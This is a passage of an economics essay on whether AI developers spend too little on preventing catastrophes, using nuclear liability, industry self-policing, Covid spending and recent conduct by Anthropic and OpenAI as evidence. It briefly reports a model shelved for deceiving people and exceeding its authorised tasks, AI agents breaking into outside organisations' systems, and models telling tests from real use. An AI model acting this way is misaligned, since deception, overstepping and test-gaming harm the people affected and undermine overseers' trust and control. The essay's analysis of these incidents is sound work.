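Developers' motives matter more. A founder may care about strangers, which pushes safety spending up, or may want to be remembered for building the first superhuman machine, which pushes it down. Such differences roughly cancel out among thousands of drillers but not among five developers, so a finding about the average firm is a poor guide to any one developer. It is even less certain whether a given developer spends too little or too much.

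This is less reassuring than it sounds, because one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. If each of five developers had a 70% chance of taking as much care as society wanted, the chance that all five did would be about 17%.

### Nuclear power as the nearest test

Nuclear power resembles AI in more of these ways than oil drilling or banking does. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including weapons, treaties and domestic safety rules. For the externality argument, power stations are a closer comparison than weapons, because companies run them for profit and their worst accidents are rare, enormous and partly irreversible.

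American law also limits what those companies can lose. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because investors feared unlimited liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), the limit for an accident at one large reactor is now about $16.3 billion. The operator's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 covered reactors then share the rest equally, up to about $166 million per reactor.

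The 2011 Fukushima disaster involved three reactors and did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American liability limit for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion, so victims of a similar disaster would be compensated for the other $42 billion or more only if Congress provided the money.

The theory predicts that such a limit leads to more reactors and less care at each one. The first effect is easier to believe. The Congressional Research Service describes the limits as crucial to establishing the industry, and the industry still says they are necessary for building new reactors, although it has an obvious interest in saying so.

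### Direction without size

Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated that the limit amounts to a subsidy of up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. They extrapolated from the premiums that operators pay for the part of the risk they still bear. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes later found that Dubin and Rothwell had misinterpreted the insurance arrangements, and correcting the error reduced the estimate to about a tenth.

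Heyes wrote in the magazine Regulation (2002) that he did not think his own figure was closer to the truth. The method assumes that someone at the insurance company knows how likely each size of accident is and has set the right premium. According to Heyes, nobody there knows this, and the real problem is "symmetric ignorance". He guessed that the subsidy was between 0.5 and 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, a sixtyfold range.

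A simple calculation shows why the answer varies so much. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million a year, for $500 million of cover. The table shows what it would cost to insure the damage between $16.3 billion and $100 billion if that premium exactly matches insurers' expected claims and every accident does at least $1 million of damage.

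| If damage must be ten times as large, it is... | Fair premium per year |
|---|---|
| about 3 times as rare | $9.5 million |
| 10 times as rare | $280,000 |
| about 32 times as rare | $3,500 |

All three rows fit the same $1.1 million premium for the first $500 million. We could learn which is right only from experience of very large accidents, and there have been too few.

A long safe record is weaker evidence than one might expect that a worse accident is unlikely. No accident at an American reactor has cost the public more than the operator's own insurance could pay. The largest payout, about $71 million, followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years. But if each reactor had a 0.075% chance of a worse accident every year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in 4,000 reactor-years. With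 95 reactors, that risk would mean one such accident about every 14 years on average.

Heyes quotes a Canadian court case from the 1990s that shows the difference between knowing an effect's direction and knowing its size. The plaintiffs were challenging Canada's limit on nuclear liability, and the economist Ralph Winter testified for them. He could conclude that the limit made accidents more likely, because operators would pay only a few cents of each dollar of damage. But he said he could not tell whether the probability was 13% or 35% higher, and did not believe that anyone could.

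Winter based his confidence about direction on the theory and an internal memo, not on accident measurements. He thought the memo showed that the electricity company Ontario Hydro had some discretion over safety and looked for cheaper alternatives. Heyes also saw little logical doubt about the direction but admitted that there were few hard results. Every American commercial reactor operates under the limit, so nobody can compare reactors with and without it. Nuclear power therefore shows how far economists will trust the direction of the theory without data, but it does not confirm that they are right to.

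### What happened when reactors had to compete

Researchers have been able to study other incentives at nuclear plants. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners sold electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners.

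In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, the economist Catherine Hausman (2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that were not. She found that safety improved at the sold reactors, where workers received less radiation and fires, unplanned power changes and serious enforcement actions became less common. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. Other researchers found that the same reactors also produced much more electricity.

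Her explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build and cheap to run, so every day of shutdown costs its owner a lot of profit. An owner that can't pass its costs on to customers has a strong reason to avoid faults that stop the reactor. On this account, the companies became more careful because they bore more of the cost of carelessness, as the theory predicts.

The result does not extend easily to catastrophes. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) notes that nobody can measure the risk of a disaster directly, so she had to assume it rises and falls with everyday faults. She also thinks the improvement depended on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants, and she still considers the owners' private incentive inadequate because their liability is limited. No regulator can shut down an AI model as readily as the NRC can shut down a reactor, so AI developers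 may not face the kind of threat that kept reactor owners careful.

### Mutual policing after Three Mile Island

Nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to check on one another. Camacho (2026) reports in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that they did so because they believed one accident could ruin them all. INPO collects operating data, inspects plants and spreads the best methods it finds. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that INPO's inspections were far more intrusive than the NRC's own.

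Here firms internalise part of an externality without a court or a tax, as Reddy would expect from the Price-Anderson Act. The owners of every reactor share the cost of a large accident at any of them, so each has a financial reason to care how the others behave. Friedman's proposal for AI companies would create a similar incentive.

But shared liability was probably not enough by itself. Congress added the shared payments in 1975, and utilities founded INPO only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. They needed an accident to show them the danger, and this one was mild enough for them to learn from it. AI developers might also get such a warning, but the first serious AI accident may not be as mild.

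It is also hard to tell how much INPO achieved. Camacho cites research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology which found that INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full power. But David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell describe how the NRC responded to the same accident with more inspections and stricter reporting, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants closed for years. Because INPO's work and the NRC's measures both followed the accident, we can't tell from the industry's improvement which mattered more.

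The arrangement may not survive new competitors. Only one of the nine companies in a federal programme to build new kinds of reactor has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others told Camacho that it was too early to commit, or that they might join later. A former NRC official said that newcomers question any expense that does not directly add to their profits. An accident would damage the reputation of the whole industry, including both the newcomers and the companies that had paid for inspections.

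### What Covid-19 can teach about the right amount

Jones used the Covid-19 pandemic as a "quite suggestive benchmark" for how much society should spend on reducing the existential risk from AI. The virus threatened to kill about 0.3% of Americans, and the country gave up nearly 4% of a year's output to limit the deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least as large, so spending on a similar scale could be reasonable.

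Jones himself notes some limits of this comparison. The pandemic was short, and few people think 4% was exactly the right amount. In an earlier paper, he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming a death rate of 0.44%.

People's willingness to give up income to stay alive depends on the people, so it should be much the same whether the danger is a virus or AI. Their response to Covid-19 is therefore evidence about D, the social loss. It is not evidence about k, the effectiveness of safety spending in the worked example. Staying at home keeps people away from a virus, but nobody knows how much we would have to spend on AI safety research to halve the risk of extinction.

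Much of the response to Covid-19 was self-interested, because staying at home also protected the person who did it. The pandemic is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer would spend to protect other people.

To deal with the missing facts, Jones ran his model 10 million times with different assumptions. In some runs, spending a year's GDP would remove almost none of the removable risk, and in others it would remove 99% of it. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year but was zero in 33% of runs. Jones chose the ranges for these assumptions, so the percentages describe his uncertainty and not a measured distribution.

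In a later Stanford business school article (Gilson, 2026), Jones said he could not name the right number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He put it at 1% of American GDP or more, which is over $310 billion a year. Like Winter, he is much surer that spending should rise than of how much. But the best amount was zero in some runs, so he could be wrong about the direction too.

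### How much should the record change someone's mind?

Suppose the premises of the externality argument alone make someone 70% confident (odds of 7 to 3) that AI developers spend too little on preventing a catastrophe. That person then reads about the drillers, the subsidiaries and the banks.

How far the evidence should move them depends on its Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the conclusion were true than if it were false. If the factor is 4, odds of 7 to 3 become 28 to 3, or about 90%.

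But the market record is about drillers and bankers, and AI differs from them in the ways described above. One way to discount evidence is to raise its Bayes factor to a power. Giving this record a quarter of its full weight reduces its Bayes factor from 4 to 4^0.25, or about 1.4. The odds are then about 3.3 to 1, or 77%. Someone who thinks AI is too different for any precedent to count goes back to 70%.

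| Treatment of the market record | Confidence in underinvestment |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 90% |
| A quarter of the weight | 77% |
| None, if the premises never depended on it | 70% |
| None, if the premises already included all of it | 37% |

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has calculated a Bayes factor for the market record, and the way economists chose which markets to study is a reason to assume a low one. The numbers measure confidence that there is a shortfall, not its size.

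The last row assumes that this person's 70% already relied on the historical record. They expected firms to neglect losses they don't bear because firms in past markets had done so. Removing the record from the 70% means dividing the odds by 4, which gives 7 to 12, or 37%. This person should also never have moved up to 90%, because that counted the same evidence twice.

This question is central to the dispute between the theory and induction readings. Two people can start out 70% confident in the premises and agree that AI is unlike any earlier industry, so precedents should count for nothing. After setting the past aside, one still thinks the argument is probably right, while the other thinks it is probably wrong. They disagree about why they believed the premises, and no further fact about AI would settle that.

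Setting the past aside could mean rejecting the comparison between AI developers and oil drillers while keeping the general belief that managers respond to costs, which evidence about the drillers helped to support. That is reasonable if AI companies are still companies in the relevant sense, but not if the reason for rejecting the comparison is that AI founders make decisions differently from other managers, because that is also a reason to doubt that the general belief applies to them.

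People are often bad at tracing where a belief came from. An economist who learned about externalities and polluted rivers in the same lecture may not know which of them convinced her. She can partly check by imagining that the studies had gone the other way, and that small Texas drillers had abandoned just as many wells after they had to buy insurance. If that would have made her less sure that firms respond to the costs they bear, then the actual results must have made her surer, and she can't discard them without losing some confidence.

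## Do AI developers behave as the theory predicts?

The behavior of AI developers is evidence that doesn't depend on comparisons with drillers, bankers and reactor owners. The most direct test would compare what developers spend on preventing a catastrophe with the best amount for society. Nobody can run this test because developers rarely publish their safety spending, and the best amount depends on how well safety work reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

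According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic has disclosed that it moved more than 100 technical staff from making its models more capable to projects such as alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If each of the reassigned staff costs $2 million a year, the move amounts to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of annual revenue at that rate. This estimate leaves out the people who already worked on safety and the computing power they use, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic spends enough.

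But the theory also implies that developers will take more care in some situations than in others, and we can look for those differences without knowing any totals.

### What the theory predicts

The theory predicts that developers will take more care to prevent harm their customers notice than harm to outsiders. Suppose two faults would each do $10 billion of damage. One would hurt customers, who would leave or claim compensation, so the developer would bear 80% of the loss. The other would hurt strangers, and the developer would bear 5%. If the faults are equally easy to prevent and the developer does some work on both, the fault that hurts strangers will end up 16 times as likely as the other.

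The theory also predicts that developers will try to limit what they can owe. In the worked example, a tax on the full harm raises the developer's costs from $9.4 billion to $15.4 billion, so it would pay up to $6 billion to prevent the tax. It has less reason to oppose lawsuits over the same catastrophe, because it could never pay most of the damages. A self-interested developer should therefore oppose rules and taxes that apply before a catastrophe more than liability afterwards, though it would still want protection from lawsuits over accidents it could pay for.

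Finally, developers should take more care when the law makes them pay for more of the harm they cause. The theory allows for some care even without that change. A company that hires safety researchers and sometimes delays a model behaves much like the developer in the worked example.

### Customers and strangers

In October 2026 Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public. According to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. Only people who have a contract with the company can get these promises, so they give Anthropic a reason to be careful with its business partners that it doesn't have with strangers. The theory predicts this, but indemnities are also common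 in ordinary software contracts.

Anthropic also warned investors that delaying or withholding a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position and its relationships with customers, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). If customers would pay for the safety of strangers, a delay to protect strangers would do less harm to those relationships. But companies list every risk they can think of in IPO filings, so the warning may not reflect experience with customers.

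In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into the computer systems of outside organisations. The harm fell on outsiders, so it was an externality in the strict sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the worst of these incidents did minimal economic damage but that a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe. Developers may have guarded outsiders' systems less carefully than their own. Or they may have failed to foresee what the agents would do, in which case their own systems were equally exposed. Nobody has compared how carefully developers guarded the two kinds of system.

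Some evidence counts against the theory. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most victims of such a weapon would be people with no connection to the company, and the safeguards can hinder honest biologists who pay for the product. The theory can explain some of this care, since a company whose model helped start an epidemic might not survive the scandal.

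Economists may have been too cynical about AI developers. When Guerreiro and colleagues first presented their model, people often doubted that a developer would choose to run a limited trial. In April 2026, Anthropic did something similar when it gave its Claude Mythos model a restricted release called Project Glasswing. Concern for strangers is not the only possible reason, because a limited release also protects the developer from scandal.

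### What developers want the law to do

In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill to make developers of the largest models take reasonable care against catastrophes. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement before any harm occurred and to hold companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. The governor vetoed the final version.

The theory predicts that a self-interested developer would prefer this. But Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, and an unselfish developer who believed that might have asked for the same change.

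By 2026 Anthropic was proposing rules that apply in advance. According to a Politico report that Merchant (2026) quotes in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, the company's draft federal bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Merchant calls the bill a bad joke.

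The proposal is hard to explain as an attempt to escape all responsibility, because a company earns nothing from a blocked model. It also makes some economic sense, since lawsuits do little to prevent damage that a company could never pay for. Its weak point is the word "imminent", which might not cover a 1% chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe, although the expected loss is $160 billion. The law would also bind Anthropic's rivals, and companies in a race like the one Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model have a selfish reason to want that.

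Some people outside the leading companies want liability instead of regulation. In *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), the psychologist Gary Marcus criticises what he calls the technolibertarian right for taking this position. He agrees that developers should pay for the damage they cause, but doesn't think this is an argument against regulating them. The judgment-proof theory supports his view for damage that exceeds a developer's assets.

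### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's S-1 supports the premise that a developer would bear only part of the loss from a catastrophe. In it, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that the harm from a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Sellers notes that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

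Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, about the cost of Hurricane Katrina. That gives it much more to lose than most start-ups, so the theory predicts that it will take more care. But it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. After a disaster, victims might have to compete with its suppliers for the money.

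Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by SpaceX, a rival developer, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about the risks to everyone else. Because the filing is meant to inform investors, this does not by itself show that Anthropic neglects outsiders. The length may be an effort to limit liability to shareholders, since investors find it harder to sue a company that has warned them.

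Guerreiro and colleagues mention recent efforts by major insurers to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. One reason may be that the losses would occur together. If 10,000 businesses used the same model and each claimed $10 million after it failed, insurers would owe $100 billion at once, whereas 10,000 factories are unlikely to burn down on the same day. Insurers may also be excluding these liabilities because they can't estimate the risk, whether it is large or small.

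The prediction that developers take more care when the law makes them pay for harm is the hardest to check, because almost no law has changed what they would owe for a catastrophe. Copyright offers a small-scale test, since researchers could compare how developers obtained books before and after Anthropic's settlement. But every developer learned of the settlement at the same time, so there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.

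Developers have also taken more care without such a law. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents describe how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, and most of the commitments in them are voluntary. The companies may have hoped to avoid compulsory rules, or they may have learned more about the risks.

### Restraint that cost something

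In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The model reportedly deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. Customers don't want an assistant that lies to them or exceeds its instructions, so the decision may have been good for business. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

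Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in this way. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. No specific security incident had prompted it (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If the delay reduced Anthropic's sales by a tenth for six weeks, the company would lose almost $800 million at its third-quarter rate. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down alone.

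Other writers suggest that slowing down could benefit the company. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, accepts that the wish to slow down may be sincere, but thinks the leading companies could also use the time to deal with the overhangs that rapid progress creates. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for a slowdown. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after news of the delay. If restraint raises a company's value, it is no evidence of concern for strangers, although one morning's trading in a newly listed share is weak evidence that it does.

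Anthropic will now wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require everyone to wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long. The theory predicts such a gap, since a company that slows down alone bears all the losses from doing so but gets only part of the benefit. Amodei might reply that the delay does little good unless rivals wait too, or that 14 days is only a first step.

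Anthropic has also given outside evaluators from the non-profit METR access similar to its employees'. This costs little but makes hidden carelessness easier to discover. DuPont could afford to pollute partly because it controlled the information about it, and a company planning to do the same would have no obvious reason to let inspectors in. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), the company cannot veto the evaluators' reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic might still be acting from self-interest if it expects inspections to reassure customers or prevent a stricter law.

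### Neglect or ignorance?

A developer may also take too little care because it underestimates the danger. To an outsider, this can look exactly like neglect of other people's losses, because safety spending in the model depends on the risk the developer believes exists multiplied by the loss it counts. The table compares three developers in the worked example, where the true initial risk is 10%.

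| Developer | Initial risk it believes in | Loss it counts | Safety spending | Spending after learning the true risk | Spending if it has to bear the full loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglects others' losses | 10% | $800 billion | $7.4 billion | $7.4 billion | $13.4 billion |
| Underestimates the risk | 0.5% | $16 trillion | $7.4 billion | $13.4 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Does both | 0.5% | $800 billion | $1.4 billion | $7.4 billion | $7.4 billion |

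The neglectful developer and the ignorant one have the same safety budget, but the last two columns show why Barnett thought that an externality calls for a tax and ignorance calls for research. A developer with both faults needs both a tax and research.

Anthropic is clearly aware of the danger. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But he might still be wrong about how well safety work reduces the risk. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development.

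Developers may also be getting worse at measuring the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become better at telling a test from real use, so a test can miss dangerous abilities. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned may decline. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI as saying that some long-term risks are hard to imagine precisely and that the only way to address them is "to ship product and learn". Learning from released products works when mistakes can be reversed.

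To tell neglect from ignorance, we would have to see how developers react to news about the risk when their own expected losses stay the same. Amodei's first essay looks like such a reaction, since he wrote that the intrusions by AI agents and the faster pace of progress had convinced him that developers should slow down, and no new liability law had prompted this. But the incidents also alarmed the public and politicians, which raised the losses a careless company could expect.

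Dangers known only inside a company would provide a cleaner test. If a developer's own researchers discover one, an ignorant developer will act on the discovery, while a neglectful one will act only if it expects outsiders to find out. Evaluators inside Anthropic might be able to observe such cases. Another test would compare how a developer handles equally uncertain risks to itself and to others. If it is merely ignorant, it should be as careless about risks to its own money as about risks to strangers' lives.

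A developer can also be ignorant of a risk because it neglected to study it. Suppose a $1 billion study would reduce society's expected losses by $10 billion but the developer's by only $500 million. A self-interested developer would not commission the study, and so would remain ignorant. A corrective tax would give it a reason to pay for the research, if the government knew enough about the risk to set the tax.

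### Founders and staff with other motives

A developer's managers may also want something besides profit. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), this status legally requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

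These arrangements make it easier for the company to protect outsiders but don't require it to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so the victims of a catastrophe could not. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which seems to him to be meant for good governance rather than AI safety.

Staff may influence AI companies more than legal structure does. Nottingham, in *Should AI companies become profit-maximizing firms?*, describes companies like Anthropic and OpenAI as at most "mission-constrained profit-maximizers". She thinks that fewer than 100 people are skilled enough to lead the most important research, and that many of them won't simply join the company that pays most. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice. He asks them to give that reason to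 the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

Even a selfish owner might take precautions to save on wages. If 1,000 researchers would each accept $200,000 a year less to work for a company they consider careful, then being careful saves the company $200 million a year. But researchers can reward only the precautions they see and understand. A reader who replied to Nottingham also thought developers need so much capital that they have every incentive to keep investors happy.

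Founders' ideals may also lead them to build dangerous systems. In the earlier example, a selfish developer would stop if it put the risk of extinction above 10%. Amodei's estimate is at least that high, yet Anthropic continues because he believes the company reduces the overall risk. If the risk were 20% without Anthropic and 18% with it, someone who valued every stranger's life as much as their own would continue. A selfish developer that thought its rivals would go ahead anyway might make the same choice, so we can infer little about a developer's motives from its decision to continue.

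Sincere founders may also be too optimistic. Amodei recalls wondering whether to work in the field at all, and people who concluded that AI was too dangerous to build are unlikely to have started an AI company. Those who did probably underestimate the danger on average. This would support Guerreiro and colleagues' assumption that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society.

### A test with a comparison group

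All this evidence is weak because it has no comparison group. We don't know how long Anthropic would have delayed its model if it had been liable for the full damage, or whether OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra if it had been liable for none. Most of the evidence also comes from Anthropic, which talks about catastrophic risk more than most companies do and may not resemble its rivals.

A change in one state's liability law would help test the theory, but less than it did with oil drillers. The largest AI developers sell the same models across the country, so a Californian law would probably affect all of them at once, leaving none for comparison. There are also too few developers to rule out chance. If a law covered two of five developers, those two would increase their safety work the most by luck one time in ten, because there are ten ways to choose two companies from five.

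Businesses that use AI agents are a better subject than AI developers, because there are many thousands of them. If Illinois made businesses pay for all the harm their agents did to outsiders and Indiana did not, researchers could compare similar firms on either side of the border, as Card and Krueger did with restaurants, and measure how much of the agents' work each firm checked before and after the law. A disagreement between federal courts or staggered insurance deadlines could allow similar comparisons, as they did in the studies of toxic waste and Texas wells.

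The same businesses could help to show whether firms ignore harm to other people or just don't know how large the danger is. A regulator could send a detailed report on how AI agents fail to a random half of the firms in each state, and to the rest a year later. If firms checked more work after reading the report, they had underestimated the danger. If they checked more only where the law had changed, they had already known enough and had been ignoring other people's losses.
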